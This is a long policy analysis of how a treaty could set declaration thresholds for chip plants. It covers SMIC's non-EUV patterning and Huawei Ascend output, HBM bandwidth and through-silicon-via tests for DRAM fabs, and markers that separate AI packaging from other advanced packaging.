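| SAQP | 19 | 2 | 12 |

Dense layers often need more than one cutting exposure, so the real numbers are higher. Ten SAQP layers would add 90 steps. If each added step ruined one die in a thousand, the fab would lose about 9% of its dies, and it would also have to pay for the extra equipment and weeks of processing.

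There is little public evidence on the actual penalty of working without EUV. A 2025 press report, reposted on the SemiWiki forum, put SMIC's 5 nm yield at around 30% and its price at 50% above TSMC's. Another forum user objected that such forecasts assume repeated litho-etch, and that self-aligned quadruple patterning is simpler, although it suits only long, regular lines. Neither post is strong evidence, but the objection can be checked against SMIC's chips.

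### What SMIC has made

Huawei, the Chinese phone and network company, bought its most advanced chips from TSMC until export controls stopped it in 2020. In late 2023 it released a phone with the Kirin 9000s, a processor made by SMIC. According to *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026), SMIC made that chip on N+2, its second 7 nm-class process generation. It made the Kirin 9030, which has been in phones since late 2025, on the third, N+3.

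Ahmad and Wagner of the research company SemiAnalysis cut open a Kirin 9030 and a cheap phone chip that TSMC made on its 6 nm process, which uses EUV. The table combines their measurements with N+2 dimensions calculated from the percentage changes they report.

| | SMIC N+2 | SMIC N+3 | TSMC 6 nm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gate pitch (nm) | 63 | 57 | 57 |
| Finest metal pitch (nm) | 40 | 32.5 | 40 |
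| Gate pitch × metal pitch (nm²) | 2,520 | 1,852 | 2,280 |
| Height of a standard cell (nm) | 252 | 228 | 240 |
| Transistors (millions per mm²) | – | 113.4 | 107.7 |

The cross-sections also show how SMIC patterned the metal layers. The finest layer has wires of alternating widths, between 21.5 and 24 nm, which is consistent with SAQP from mandrels 130 nm apart. The next two layers have pitches of 38 and 40 nm, the limit for double patterning. Some of the higher wiring has a pitch of 80 to 82 nm, the limit for a single exposure. The finest metal layers in TSMC's chip have a pitch of about 40 nm and don't need quadruple patterning. SMIC therefore uses SAQP, but only where it has to, which supports the more optimistic forum user.

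N+3 is still not a 5 nm process. TSMC's 5 nm process has a pitch product of 1,428 nm². *SMIC N+3 Confirmed*, by the Canadian chip teardown company TechInsights, found N+3 "significantly less scaled" than TSMC's and Samsung's 5 nm processes. Tom's Hardware also quotes TechInsights as expecting "significant yield challenges", mainly because of the tight metal pitch.

Ahmad and Wagner think a further generation could match the density of TSMC's 5 nm process, about 138 million transistors per square millimeter. SMIC would have to use SAQP on at least one more metal layer, and they expect this generation to take longer and cost more than the last. Epoch AI considers a 5 nm equivalent the most advanced process SMIC can reach before the end of the decade. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *China can make advanced chips without EUV, but the bill keeps growing*, reports that experts think going further is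 unlikely to be economically viable. This is only mildly reassuring for a treaty, because a government that wants hidden AI chips can run a fab at a loss.

### How many AI chips this route produces

For years, many of Huawei's Ascend AI chips used dies made outside China. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025) estimates that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC in violation of export controls. It estimates Huawei's output at 507,000 chips in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025, and concludes that both figures would have been much lower without the TSMC dies. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million chips in 2026, with computing power equal to 880,000 H100s, or less than 4% of what Nvidia will ship.

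About 1.07 million of the 2026 chips belong to the new Ascend 950 series, which depends far more on SMIC. Each contains two logic dies of about 400 mm², whereas the older Ascend 910C has two of about 665 mm². Epoch AI thinks that Huawei chose smaller dies to improve yield. The simplest model of yield shows how much this helps:

Yield = e^(−A × D)

A is the die area in square centimeters and D is the number of fatal defects per square centimeter. SMIC doesn't publish its defect density, so the two values in the table are only examples.

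| Die | Area (mm²) | Yield at D = 0.1 | Yield at D = 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kirin 9030 (phone) | 140 | 87% | 66% |
| Ascend 950 | 400 | 67% | 30% |
| Ascend 910C | 665 | 51% | 14% |

At the higher defect density, a wafer of Ascend 950 dies has more than twice as much working silicon as a wafer of Ascend 910C dies. A yield percentage also means little without the die size. Under the same model, if SMIC got a 30% yield on a 140 mm² phone chip, it would get about 3% on an Ascend 950 die. Huawei can presumably salvage some defective dies, as Nvidia does, so actual losses are probably smaller.

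With 143 whole dies to a wafer, the 950 series needs about 15,000 wafers a year if every die works, or 50,000 (about 4,200 a month) at a yield of 30%. Patel and colleagues forecast that SMIC could process 60,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and below in 2026, up from 45,000 at the end of 2025, so the Ascend 950 would take up about 7% of that capacity. But TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) cites Nikkei sources who put the whole country's output at these nodes at fewer than 20,000 wafers, presumably per month, which would raise the share to at least 21%. The gap may partly reflect the difference between installed capacity and actual output, but an inspectorate that relied on outside estimates would start with an error of more than a factor of two.

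Epoch AI and Patel et al. both think that memory limits Ascend production more than logic does. Even so, logic made without EUV is already good enough for a hidden training cluster. An Ascend 950 has a TPP of about 8,000, half that of an H100, so a wafer carries about 36 H100-equivalents before yield losses. At 30% yield, 30 wafers would supply a cluster large enough for a 10^24 FLOP training run in 90 days.

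### Why counting machines doesn't work

A threshold based on EUV would exempt other fabs besides SMIC's. It would have exempted the TSMC line that made Nvidia's A100, because that line ran TSMC's original 7 nm process and TSMC first used EUV on a successor. Intel's 10 nm process didn't use EUV either.

A threshold based on immersion scanners would be too broad, because it would add ordinary 28 nm production lines and memory fabs to the list of declared plants. Without water, a 193 nm scanner has an NA of at most about 0.93 and can't print a pitch below 104 nm, so a 28 nm line needs immersion for its 90 nm metal pitch. Memory fabs use the same immersion scanners.

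Naming particular scanner models in the annex instead would not show which kind of chip a fab makes, because a scanner such as ASML's NXT:1980 can make either. Patel and colleagues write that this immersion scanner, which China may still buy, is "perfectly capable" of 7 nm-class logic, and probably of more if someone subsidizes the low yield and throughput. ASML's delivery records will also become a less complete list of the scanners in China. Kwang and Lee report in *Can China's chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?* that China has apparently begun mass production of its own immersion scanners.

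The US government faced the same choice when it wrote its export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) describes the controls as calibrated to affect advanced-node production without significantly affecting commercial supply chains, and acknowledges that calibrated controls tend to be more complex. Negotiators can calibrate a declaration threshold in at least three ways without referring to EUV.

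### A demonstrated pitch

A plant could become declarable once it has made a working chip at or below a stated pitch, whatever machines it used. Both SMIC processes in the table are far below 6,000 nm², so the fabs that run them would have to be declared.

TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis* shows that a laboratory can reconstruct the fin, gate and metal pitches and the complete set of masks from a phone processor on sale. Before TechInsights measured the Kirin 9030, observers disagreed about whether it was a 5 nm, 6 nm or improved N+2 chip.

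A state could hide a process by never selling its chips. If a fab sends all its AI dies to a government data center, no laboratory can get one to cut open. A teardown also identifies the process better than the fab that used it. Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC is licensing N+2 and N+3 to Hua Hong, China's second-largest foundry, at the government's direction, so chips from the two companies may be hard to tell apart. The owner of a pilot line could also claim that production hasn't started. The annex could address this by counting the first working test chip instead of the first sale, but that wouldn't reveal a secret plant.

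A fab with no advanced production would face very little burden. The owner of a 28 nm line would confirm that its finest pitches are above the limit and might hand over a few sample dies. A competitor with an electron microscope could learn the pitches from the same dies.

A chip has many metal layers, so the wording of the threshold needs care. SMIC's finest metal pitch, 32.5 nm, is tighter than the 36 nm in the first processors on Intel's 18A process, although 18A is much denser overall. At 6,000 nm², the choice of layer does not change the result for any fab in the table. It would matter for a second, stricter threshold used to decide which plants inspectors visit, so for that threshold the annex should name the layer or use transistor density.

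### A line that could convert

A rule based on pitch doesn't cover a fab that has never made chips at the stated pitch but soon could. Negotiators could extend the rule to any production line that its owner could convert to that pitch within, for example, twelve months.

A 28 nm line already has the immersion scanners needed for a 7 nm-class process. To convert it, the owner would need more deposition and etching tools for spacers and fins, tighter control of overlay, and above all a tested recipe. The line would also process fewer wafers. If a 28 nm wafer takes 10 immersion exposures and a 7 nm-class wafer takes 40, a line that started 40,000 wafers a month could start only 10,000 with the same scanners. That is still more than twice what Huawei seems to need for the Ascend 950.

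The closest real case is Hua Hong. According to heise online, it has reportedly started 7 nm production, probably on older ASML scanners, with enough capacity for small-scale output by the end of 2026. Public figures for how long a conversion takes are scarce, so an estimate in months could easily sound reasonable without any evidence to support it.

The inspection schedule is a better basis for the stated period. Epoch AI allows five months between starting a memory wafer and finishing an Ascend chip. If logic takes about as long and inspectors visit once a year, a line that takes at least seven months to convert can't deliver chips before the next visit, but a faster one could. The stated period would therefore be at least seven months with yearly visits and about one month with visits every six months. Exempt lines would still need occasional checks, because this reasoning assumes that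 inspectors visit them.

A state can make a fab conversion look slower than it would be. It can store the necessary tools in a warehouse in another city. Patel and colleagues describe SMIC stockpiling large amounts of equipment before new export controls took effect, and Huawei building fabs through a network of shell companies. The process recipe is even easier to conceal because it depends mostly on data and experienced staff. When SMIC licenses a process to another foundry, that foundry's conversion time might fall by years without any change on the factory floor.

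Under this rule, an honest fab owner would have to disclose all its tools, their spare capacity, the overlay they achieve and its expansion plans to show that its line couldn't convert in time. Competitors could work out its costs from that information. Two honest engineers could also differ by six months in their estimates of the conversion time from the same list.

A duty to give notice would achieve most of the same purpose with less burden. Any fab with immersion scanners would have to report before it licensed, installed or tested a process below the pitch limit. A fab that kept making 28 nm chips would have nothing more to file. A state could break the rule in secret, but a single wafer patterned below the limit at an undeclared plant would prove the breach, without a dispute over how many months a conversion should take.

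### Counting AI dies

The third rule would require a plant to declare if it made more than a set number of AI dies by any process, including EUV, DUV, a dense planar process, or a method nobody has tried yet.

A test of actual output would catch a phone-chip line only after the line had switched to AI chips, and output can change quickly. SMIC makes phone processors and Ascend dies on the same lines, and Patel and colleagues say Ascend's share is small because the smaller phone chips made better business sense. They estimate that SMIC could make tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if it gave them all its advanced capacity.

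A state could also dispute what counts as an AI die. The Kirin 9030, a phone processor, has three small AI cores of the Ascend family, so inspectors couldn't identify an AI die by its matrix circuits alone. A minimum die size wouldn't work well either, since Huawei has already moved from 665 mm² dies to 400 mm² dies for reasons unrelated to inspections. A fab could also make the dies now and leave them unpackaged. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to make more Ascend dies in 2025 than Huawei could match with memory. Inspectors who counted only finished chips would miss the unpackaged dies.

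To show that it makes phone chips rather than AI chips, a fab would have to let inspectors sample wafers from its line or disclose how many wafers it runs for each customer. Foundries guard that information closely, and their customers would also object.

The output count is therefore a poor test of which fabs to declare, but it is useful for fabs that the pitch rule already covers to report it. TSMC, for example, made 2.9 million Ascend dies, and its 7 nm lines would have been on any list based on pitch. If TSMC had also had to report how many large AI dies it made for each customer, inspectors could have asked where those dies went, whatever company name was on the order.

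## High-bandwidth memory and the DRAM behind it

If memory limits Huawei's Ascend output more than logic does, a declaration rule covering only logic fabs would miss the plants that most limit that output. A rule aimed at HBM would burden few other industries, but HBM production starts on ordinary DRAM lines, so negotiators have to decide where on those lines the duty to declare begins.

### Why AI chips need fast memory

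Bandwidth is the amount of data that a processor can read from memory each second. An H100 can read 3.35 TB per second, or about 1.7 trillion 16-bit numbers. It can also do 989 trillion operations per second on such numbers. To run at that rate, it has to do about 590 operations on each number it reads.

Running a language model for one person leaves most of an H100's circuits idle, because the chip can't read the model's weights (the numbers set by training) from memory fast enough to keep them busy. To produce each fragment of a word, the chip uses each weight for one multiplication and one addition. If the model has 70 billion weights of one byte each, an H100 needs about a forty-eighth of a second to read them all, so it can produce at most 48 fragments a second for that person. Operators get around this by serving hundreds of people at once, so that the chip reads the weights once for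 all of them. But the chip must also store and read a record of each conversation, which takes more memory and bandwidth.

The imbalance is growing. In August 2026 an engineer from Micron, the American memory maker, told the Hot Chips conference that computing performance rises about threefold every two years, while HBM bandwidth rises less than twofold (Tom's Hardware, *Micron warns HBM wafer penalty is widening with every generation*, 2026). At those rates, the ratio of computing performance to bandwidth grows by more than half every two years.

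### How a manufacturer builds a stack

A DRAM cell stores one bit as charge in a capacitor and uses one transistor to control access. For HBM, the fab also etches thousands of narrow holes into each die and fills them with copper to make through-silicon vias (TSVs). The manufacturer then grinds down the back of the wafer until the copper shows and adds a small solder bump to each via.

The DRAM dies sit on a base die, which passes data between the stack and the processor. Samsung and Micron bond the dies using heat and pressure, with a thin film between each pair. SK hynix melts all the solder bumps in one pass and then fills the gaps with a molding compound. The manufacturer tests the finished stack before shipping because a bad stack can ruin the expensive processor next to it.

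Taller stacks are more likely to contain a failed bond. If 1% of bonds fail, 89% of 12-die stacks survive, but if 5% fail, only 54% do. SK hynix said at Hot Chips that the whole stack may be at most 775 microns thick until the industry adopts hybrid bonding, which joins the copper of neighboring dies without solder. The company doesn't expect the industry to adopt it before HBM5.

HBM also needs about three times the wafer area of ordinary DDR5 memory for the same capacity, according to Micron. An HBM4 die has 256 banks (blocks of cells that the chip can read independently), while a DDR5 die has 32, and the extra wiring takes up room. A Micron engineer said that memory makes up about 90% of the silicon in a package with two GPUs. So a hidden AI chip project would need many more memory wafers than logic wafers.

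### A bandwidth threshold that names no generation

In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put HBM under export control for the first time, as entry 3A090.c. The rule mentions no generation. It applies to any DRAM stack with a "memory bandwidth density" above 2 GB per second per square millimeter:

Memory bandwidth density = bandwidth of the package or stack ÷ its area

BIS limited bandwidth per unit area because a limit on bandwidth alone would be easy to get around. A chip designer could use a larger number of small, slower stacks, each under the limit, at little extra cost. The rule also covers DRAM that doesn't follow the standards of JEDEC, the industry body that defines HBM, so a manufacturer can't avoid the rule by inventing its own format.

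BIS says that all the HBM stacks then in production exceeded the threshold. The table can be used to check this. Bandwidth is the number of data connections times the speed of each, divided by eight to convert bits to bytes. For HBM3E that is 1,024 × 9.6 ÷ 8, or 1,229 GB per second. The package areas are approximate.

| Generation | Bandwidth per stack (GB/s) | Capacity (GB) | DRAM dies in stack | Base-die process | Area (mm²) | GB/s per mm² |
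| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HBM2 | 256 | 4–8 | 4–8 | DRAM | 92 | 2.8 |
| HBM2E | 461 | 16 | 8 | DRAM | 110 | 4.2 |
| HBM3 | 819 | 16–24 | 8–12 | DRAM | 110 | 7.4 |
| HBM3E | 1,229 | 24–36 | 8–12 | DRAM | 121 | 10.2 |
| HBM4 | 2,048 | 36–48 | 12–16 | 12 nm logic (SK hynix), 4 nm logic (Samsung), DRAM (Micron) | 140 | 14.6 |

Even HBM2, which Nvidia used in the V100 in 2017, exceeds the threshold. Ordinary memory is far below it. A GDDR7 chip, the fast type on gaming cards, supplies 112 to 128 GB per second from a package of about 168 mm², or roughly 0.7 GB per second per mm². A single DDR5 die supplies about 8 GB per second. The gap between HBM and ordinary memory is wide enough that small errors in the areas don't change which side of the threshold each type falls on.

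The agreement could adopt the number almost unchanged, but it should always divide by the area of the stack itself. Under the US rule, the exporter divides by the area of the package when a stack sits inside one, so a manufacturer could put an HBM2 stack in a 130 mm² package and get just under 2. This loophole is less useful for newer memory, because HBM3E would need a package of more than 600 mm², and several packages that large would not fit close to a processor. Using the stack's area would close the loophole for all generations.

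The rule has a partial exemption for stacks below 3.3 GB per second per square millimeter. American and allied companies may send them to packaging plants that American or allied companies own and operate in China, if they track the stacks sent and returned. According to Mondaq, this in practice helps only HBM2, which is consistent with the table. The tracking condition is the more useful part for a treaty because it is a small-scale system of accounting for HBM at the packaging plant.

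BIS also exempts HBM that already sits beside a processor, because other entries control the finished chip. An agreement needs the same distinction to avoid counting the same memory twice. The US rule of November 2026 on remote access to data centers leaves out stand-alone HBM, which does no computing until it is connected to a processor (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026).

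HBM4 changes who makes the base die. SK hynix gets its base dies from TSMC's 12 nm process, which a 6,000 nm² pitch limit would already cover. Tom's Hardware reports that Micron will move to a TSMC base die with HBM4E, around 2027. Each stack has exactly one base die, so a foundry's deliveries would give inspectors an upper limit on the number of stacks from a source other than the stack maker. The move to HBM4 is happening quickly, and Samsung expected it to bring in well over 60% of its HBM revenue in the second half of 2026 (Chen, 2026, *Samsung sees tripled HBM4 sales in 3Q26*).

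### Defining the DRAM itself

A bandwidth test works on a finished stack, but the US uses a different definition for the fab that makes the DRAM wafers. BIS has had to rewrite that definition twice.

In October 2022 BIS defined advanced DRAM by a half-pitch of 18 nm or less, which left two ways around the rule. One was a more compact cell. A conventional DRAM cell has an area of six times the square of the half-pitch, written 6F². At 18 nm that is 6 × 18² = 1,944 nm², or about 0.0019 µm². Engineers are working on 4F² cells, in which the transistor stands upright. A 4F² cell at 19 nm would take up 1,444 nm², about a quarter less than the conventional 18 nm cell, but the rule would not have covered it. The other way was to stack the dies, which increases the memory in a given area without changing the half-pitch. The definition therefore missed HBM, as BIS acknowledged.

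In December 2024 BIS replaced the half-pitch with two alternative tests, counting DRAM as advanced if its cell area was below 0.0019 µm² or its memory density was above 0.288 gigabits per square millimeter. Both numbers came from the IRDS roadmap's 18 nm entry. At 1,944 nm² per cell, a square millimeter filled with cells would hold 0.51 gigabits, so the roadmap's density implies that cells take up 56% of the die.

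Six weeks later the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) loosened the limits to a cell area of 0.0026 µm² and a density of 0.20 gigabits per square millimeter, so that they covered more fabs. It explained that the roadmap describes a theoretical 18 nm DRAM, while manufacturers' products of that class have larger cells. With the usual 6F² cell layout, 0.0026 µm² corresponds to a half-pitch of about 21 nm.

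The correction extended the rule to CXMT, China's leading DRAM maker. TechInsights took apart one of CXMT's DDR5 chips and found 16 gigabits on a 67 mm² die, a density of 0.24 gigabits per mm², with a cell of about 0.0020 µm². The December thresholds would have narrowly missed that chip on both density and cell size, but the January thresholds cover it. BIS didn't name CXMT, but it said the revision extended controls to DRAM plants that the December rule had missed.

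The density threshold was in gigabits per square millimeter, but a note to the December rule mistakenly gave gigabytes as the unit for measuring capacity. An eight-die HBM3E stack holds 24 GB in 121 mm², which is 0.20 GB/mm² or 1.6 Gb/mm². An exporter who followed the note literally would have concluded that the stack wasn't advanced. BIS corrected the note in January.

The January rule also added a test based on "more than 3000 through-silicon vias per die" rather than on cells. BIS gives little explanation beyond wanting to be sure of covering all the DRAM it meant to. The test has a clear advantage at a fab because the vias are visible on a single die, while the density of a stack can be measured only after stacking, which may happen in another building.

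A threshold of 3,000 through-silicon vias (TSVs) per die separates HBM well from other DRAM that uses TSVs. Server memory makers also stack DDR dies with TSVs, but use far fewer per die. Samsung said in 2016 that each die in its HBM2 had over 5,000 TSVs, more than 36 times as many as a stacked DDR4 die, which implies about 140 in the DDR4 die.

A manufacturer could evade a limit on vias per die by splitting one die into two smaller ones with half the vias each, a kind of evasion that BIS avoided in the bandwidth rule. Vias per square millimeter would be a better measure. Samsung's HBM2 had more than 50, and a stacked DDR4 die has perhaps 3, so a limit of 10 would be well clear of both.

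### Wafer, via or stack

A duty to declare memory production could begin at the DRAM wafer, at the step where the fab makes the through-silicon vias, or at the finished stack. The choice determines how much ordinary memory the agreement covers.

HBM accounted for about 20% of DRAM makers' wafer capacity in September 2026, and a Samsung executive expected nearly 30% in 2027, according to CNA's *Samsung Electronics says HBM to account for nearly 30% of industry DRAM*. If a duty to declare applied to DRAM wafers, about 80 of every 100 wafers it covered would therefore go into something other than HBM. Because HBM takes three times as much wafer area per bit as other DRAM, its 20% of wafers yields only about 8% of the world's DRAM bits.

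Customers for the other 80 wafers are already short of memory. SEMI's *Demand-Driven Memory Chip Shortage and Recommended Federal Actions* (2026), a letter from the industry's trade association to four members of the US cabinet, lists laptops, phones, tablets, cars, appliances, and defense and aerospace equipment among the products affected. SEMI also warns against government measures that distort capacity decisions. A cap on DRAM wafers would distort those decisions, but a duty to report would not.

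The number of plants is less of a problem. Samsung, SK hynix, Micron and CXMT together earn about 97% of the world's DRAM revenue, so even a broad rule would involve few companies. But they would dislike disclosing output. Contract prices for conventional DRAM rose by more than 90% in the first quarter of 2026, and when prices move that fast, a competitor's monthly wafer plan is valuable information.

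DRAM wafers are still worth looking at because makers move capacity between products as prices change. In July 2026, Samsung and SK hynix were reportedly putting their spare or flexible capacity into server DDR5 while keeping up the HBM volumes they had promised customers (Wang, 2026, *Samsung, SK Hynix prioritize DDR5 as margins near HBM levels*). Capacity could move to HBM just as easily if the plant has tools for making vias. Samsung's HBM wafer starts may rise from about 180,000 a month in 2026 to 250,000 in 2027, according to an industry estimate (卜, 2026, *三星：明年HBM将占DRAM产能近30%*).

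A declaration duty at the via step would exclude nearly all other DRAM products. HBM and DDR5 dies have different designs, and a fab can't convert one into the other once it has started processing the wafer. Inspectors can tell the wafers apart after this step. The duty would cover about 20% of DRAM wafers in 2026, almost none of them for phones or cars. It would also give inspectors some notice, because the dies still have to be stacked and packaged.

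A duty that applied only to finished stacks would cover the same memory later. Stacks are also very easy to hide. An H100 has five, so the 325 H100s needed for a hidden training run at the draft's limit contain 1,625 stacks. Without trays or wrapping, those stacks would fill about 150 cubic centimeters, which is less than a coffee cup holds.

Stacking plants still need to be on the list because they are often separate from the fab. Semiconductor Engineering's *Chip Industry Week in Review* reports that in January 2026 SK hynix announced a $12.9 billion plant in Cheongju, South Korea, just for packaging HBM, while another of its plants, M15X, was about to start processing HBM wafers. If an annex covered "HBM plants" without further detail, the owner could argue that neither plant makes HBM, since M15X only makes the dies and the packaging plant only assembles them.

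The best rule would probably require full declarations from any plant that makes or stacks DRAM dies with more than 10 vias per square millimeter. Inspectors could then compare the numbers of dies made, dies stacked and stacks shipped. Other DRAM fabs that meet the US cell or density test would only have to state that they make no such dies, and give notice before installing tools to make them.

### HBM made in China

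CXMT began trial production of HBM3E in the summer of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* reports that Alibaba's chip unit T-Head and the AI chip company Cambricon were testing the memory and could use it in commercial products in 2027. By late October CXMT was reportedly ready to start regular production even though only 20% to 30% of its output worked (Hess, 2026, *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market*).

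HardverFokusz.hu's *2026 végén indul a CXMT HBM3E tömeggyártása* (2026), a short Hungarian news item, reports yields of about 30% for die fabrication and 70% for stacking, or 21% overall. It also reports that CXMT's stacks perform more like HBM3 than HBM3E, which would still put them at more than three times the US bandwidth threshold.

The same item lists CXMT's design at 3,000 vias per layer. If that is right, the design just misses the US threshold of "more than 3000". The item gives no source for the number, which may be rounded. Missing the threshold would make no difference under US rules, since CXMT's recent DRAM meets the tests for cell area and density anyway. But an annex that relied on the via count alone could miss a plant making this design. The same die would have roughly 25 vias per square millimeter, well above a limit of 10.

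As with logic, low yield would not stop a government that wants a hidden cluster. By the approximation used earlier for logic wafers, a 300 mm wafer holds about 520 HBM dies of 121 mm², enough for 65 eight-die stacks. At a yield of 20%, 13 stacks would work, so the 1,625 stacks for the hidden cluster would take about 125 wafers. CXMT's total DRAM capacity was due to reach about 350,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, according to unnamed sources cited in *Американские санкции отрезали Китай от передовых чипов* (2026), a Russian news report. Those 125 wafers would be less than 0.04% of one month's capacity.

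CXMT would need to make much more HBM to supply Huawei's own business. If it used 5% of its wafers for HBM at the same yield, it would make about 230,000 stacks a month. At five or six stacks per chip, that would be enough for roughly half a million chips a year, about half of Epoch AI's estimate for the Ascend 950 series in 2026.

In September 2025 Huawei announced its own HBM for the Ascend 950. One version of the chip would have 128 GB of a low-cost memory called HiBL 1.0, with a total bandwidth of 1.6 TB per second, and another would have 144 GB of the faster HiZQ 2.0, with 4 TB per second. Huawei didn't say who would make the dies. A declaration rule should therefore apply to the plant that makes them, whatever company's name is on the memory.

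HiBL could also be the first HBM to fall close to the bandwidth threshold. The chip's stacks deliver 1.6 TB per second in total, so they meet the test only if their combined area is below 800 mm². Six stacks of 121 mm² would provide 2.2 GB per second per square millimeter, and seven would provide 1.9. Huawei would more likely use four or fewer, but a manufacturer of cheap, slow HBM could fall below the threshold without trying to evade it. The via test would still apply.

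### Accelerators without HBM

All of these tests assume that a serious AI chip uses HBM. Some don't.

The gaming card is the simplest substitute. Nvidia's RTX 4090 has a TPP of roughly 5,300 and 24 GB of GDDR6X memory with a bandwidth of about 1 TB per second. Three of them nearly match an H100's balance of computing and memory, with about the same TPP, 72 GB of memory instead of 80, and 3 TB per second of bandwidth instead of 3.35. However, each card exchanges data with the others at up to 64 GB per second, compared with 900 GB per second for H100s in the same server. Gaming cards are therefore a poor way to train a large model, but a good way to run one or more small ones.

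LPDDR, the low-power memory in phones, offers a lot of capacity at low speed. Nvidia's Grace processor reads its LPDDR5X at about 500 GB per second, less than a sixth of the H100's memory speed. Companies are still designing data-center products around it. Qualcomm announced the AI200, a 2026 card with 768 GB of LPDDR for running trained models. Semiconductor Engineering reports that Cadence, which supplies ready-made circuit designs, has a new LPDDR5X design for data centers. A card like the AI200 can hold a very large model but reads it slowly. Any memory threshold that covered its LPDDR would also cover the memory in every phone.

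The most serious gap is SRAM, the fast memory built into the logic die. It needs six transistors for each bit, so a chip can't hold much of it. The American company Groq put 230 MB on each chip and needed 576 chips to run a model with 70 billion weights. Cerebras, another American company, makes a single processor out of almost an entire wafer to fit 44 GB. Neither design uses HBM, so neither needs 2.5D packaging to attach it.

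In January 2026 OpenAI agreed to add 750 megawatts of Cerebras computing. Each Cerebras system contains one wafer-sized processor and draws up to 23 kilowatts, so the deal would involve about 32,600 processors if all of that power went to systems running at their maximum. Inspectors who monitored only HBM and packaging plants would miss these processors.

A threshold at the logic fab would still catch AI chips made without HBM. TSMC makes the Cerebras processor at 5 nm, and it makes the RTX 4090's die on the same 4N process as the H100's. GlobalFoundries made Groq's chip at 14 nm, on a process licensed from Samsung with a pitch product of 4,992 nm². All three processes fall under a pitch-product limit of 6,000 nm². The case for setting the logic threshold at 16/14 nm assumed that HBM tracking would catch AI chips from older fabs. SRAM designs weaken that case, because a 28 nm fab could make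 an SRAM chip that no HBM or packaging rule would cover. The chip would be a poor one, since 28 nm transistors take up several times the area of those on newer processes, and it would take thousands of such chips to hold a model that a single H100 can store.

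## Telling AI packaging from other advanced packaging

Most AI chips use HBM, which a packaging plant has to join to the logic. AI chips also take up most of the world's CoWoS capacity, so packaging plants are a natural place to set a declaration threshold. But manufacturers use the same techniques for phones, gaming PCs and cameras, so an annex that listed plants by technique would include many that have never handled an AI chip.

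### What the methods do

In an ordinary package, the die sits face down on a substrate, a small circuit board of resin and copper. Solder bumps roughly 130 microns apart connect the two. The wiring in the substrate is too coarse for standard HBM. Each of the advanced methods puts finer wiring between the dies.

TSMC sells three versions of CoWoS. In CoWoS-S, the dies sit on a silicon interposer. According to AnandTech's *3DFabric*, TSMC often makes these interposers on a roughly 65 nm process. According to TSMC's *CoWoS*, CoWoS-R replaces the silicon with a flexible layer of polymer and copper whose wires are at least 4 microns apart from center to center. CoWoS-L adds small silicon bridges to that layer wherever two dies need denser wiring. Nvidia uses CoWoS-L for Blackwell, and DIGITIMES expects this version to reach 75% of TSMC's CoWoS work in the last quarter of 2026.

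TSMC's list of CoWoS products starts in 2012 with an FPGA (a chip that its buyer can reconfigure) from the American company Xilinx. Later entries include a Huawei server processor, Fujitsu's A64FX processor for supercomputers, and MediaTek's networking chips.

Intel's EMIB replaces the interposer with a silicon bridge embedded in the substrate under the edges of two neighboring dies. This costs less because the bridge is much smaller than an interposer. Intel's Xeon server processors have used EMIB since 2023. A newer version, EMIB-T, is due to enter high-volume production for customers in 2027, and TrendForce's *Advanced Packaging* (2026) reports interest from major designers of custom chips. Samsung's I-Cube comes with either a silicon interposer or embedded bridges. Its best-known customers are AI chip designers, such as Baidu and the Korean company Rebellions.

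In fan-out packaging, the plant sets the dies in molding compound and builds thin layers of copper wiring directly on them. The wiring fans out beyond the edges of the dies. Apple's phone processors have used TSMC's version since 2016. AMD used fan-out wiring in the Radeon RX 7900 XTX, a gaming card, to connect the main graphics die to six smaller cache dies.

Hybrid bonding is a form of 3D packaging in which the manufacturer polishes two dies or wafers almost perfectly flat and presses them together so that their copper pads fuse. AMD uses it to attach extra cache memory to some of its gaming processors. Sony has used it since 2016 to join the pixel wafer of its phone camera sensors to a logic wafer, and the Chinese memory maker YMTC uses it to build flash storage.

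Panel-level packaging processes dies on a large rectangular panel, which wastes less area at the edges than a round wafer. Samsung used it for the processor of a 2018 smartwatch. According to TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Supply-Demand Gap Reportedly Seen Narrowing from 20% to 10%* (2026), TSMC's version for AI chips, CoPoS, is due to start pilot production in mid-2027, with Nvidia as the expected first customer.

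### Why "2.5D or 3D" is too broad

Negotiators could copy either of two existing legal definitions, but both would count a phone camera sensor made of two bonded wafers as advanced, however old its transistors are. The US Treasury Department's *Advanced packaging* (2024), part of a rule restricting American investment in Chinese technology companies, covers any packaging that supports 2.5D or 3D assembly, "such as by directly attaching one or more die or wafer". The chip subsidy rule in the eCFR counts a packaging plant as making legacy chips only if it doesn't use advanced 3D integration.

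The breadth suits the investment rule. Investors must also notify the government of deals with Chinese companies that package ordinary chips. When commenters called this requirement too broad, the Treasury Department kept it because it wanted to see those deals. But an investor files a notice when it makes a deal, while a plant under a treaty would have to report year after year. Including camera and flash memory plants would take up inspectors' time without giving them any information about AI chips.

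### Five possible markers

One marker of AI packaging is HBM placed beside logic. A packaging plant can't attach HBM to a processor by accident, and its owner has to buy the stacks from one of a handful of companies. Deloitte notes that the US has begun to identify where HBM and logic are combined, and expects that packaging companies will have to disclose more. The marker also includes some ordinary products. Broadcom's Jericho router chips hold queued data packets in HBM. AMD used the 7 nm Vega 20, with the same four HBM stacks, in both a data-center accelerator and the Radeon VII, a 2019 gaming card. The marker misses chips that rely on SRAM, such as Groq's.

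**Interposer area.** A scanner can print a field of at most 26 by 33 mm, or 858 mm², in one exposure, and the industry measures interposers in multiples of this field. An H100's logic die and five HBM stacks cover about 1.6 fields, so a threshold of one field would include it. That threshold would also include NEC's Aurora, a processor for weather and engineering simulations, whose die and six HBM stacks cover about 1.2 fields. A threshold of two fields would exclude the Aurora but might also exclude the H100. In 2019, TSMC described a 1,700 mm² interposer, just under two fields, that could hold one full-size die and six HBM stacks.

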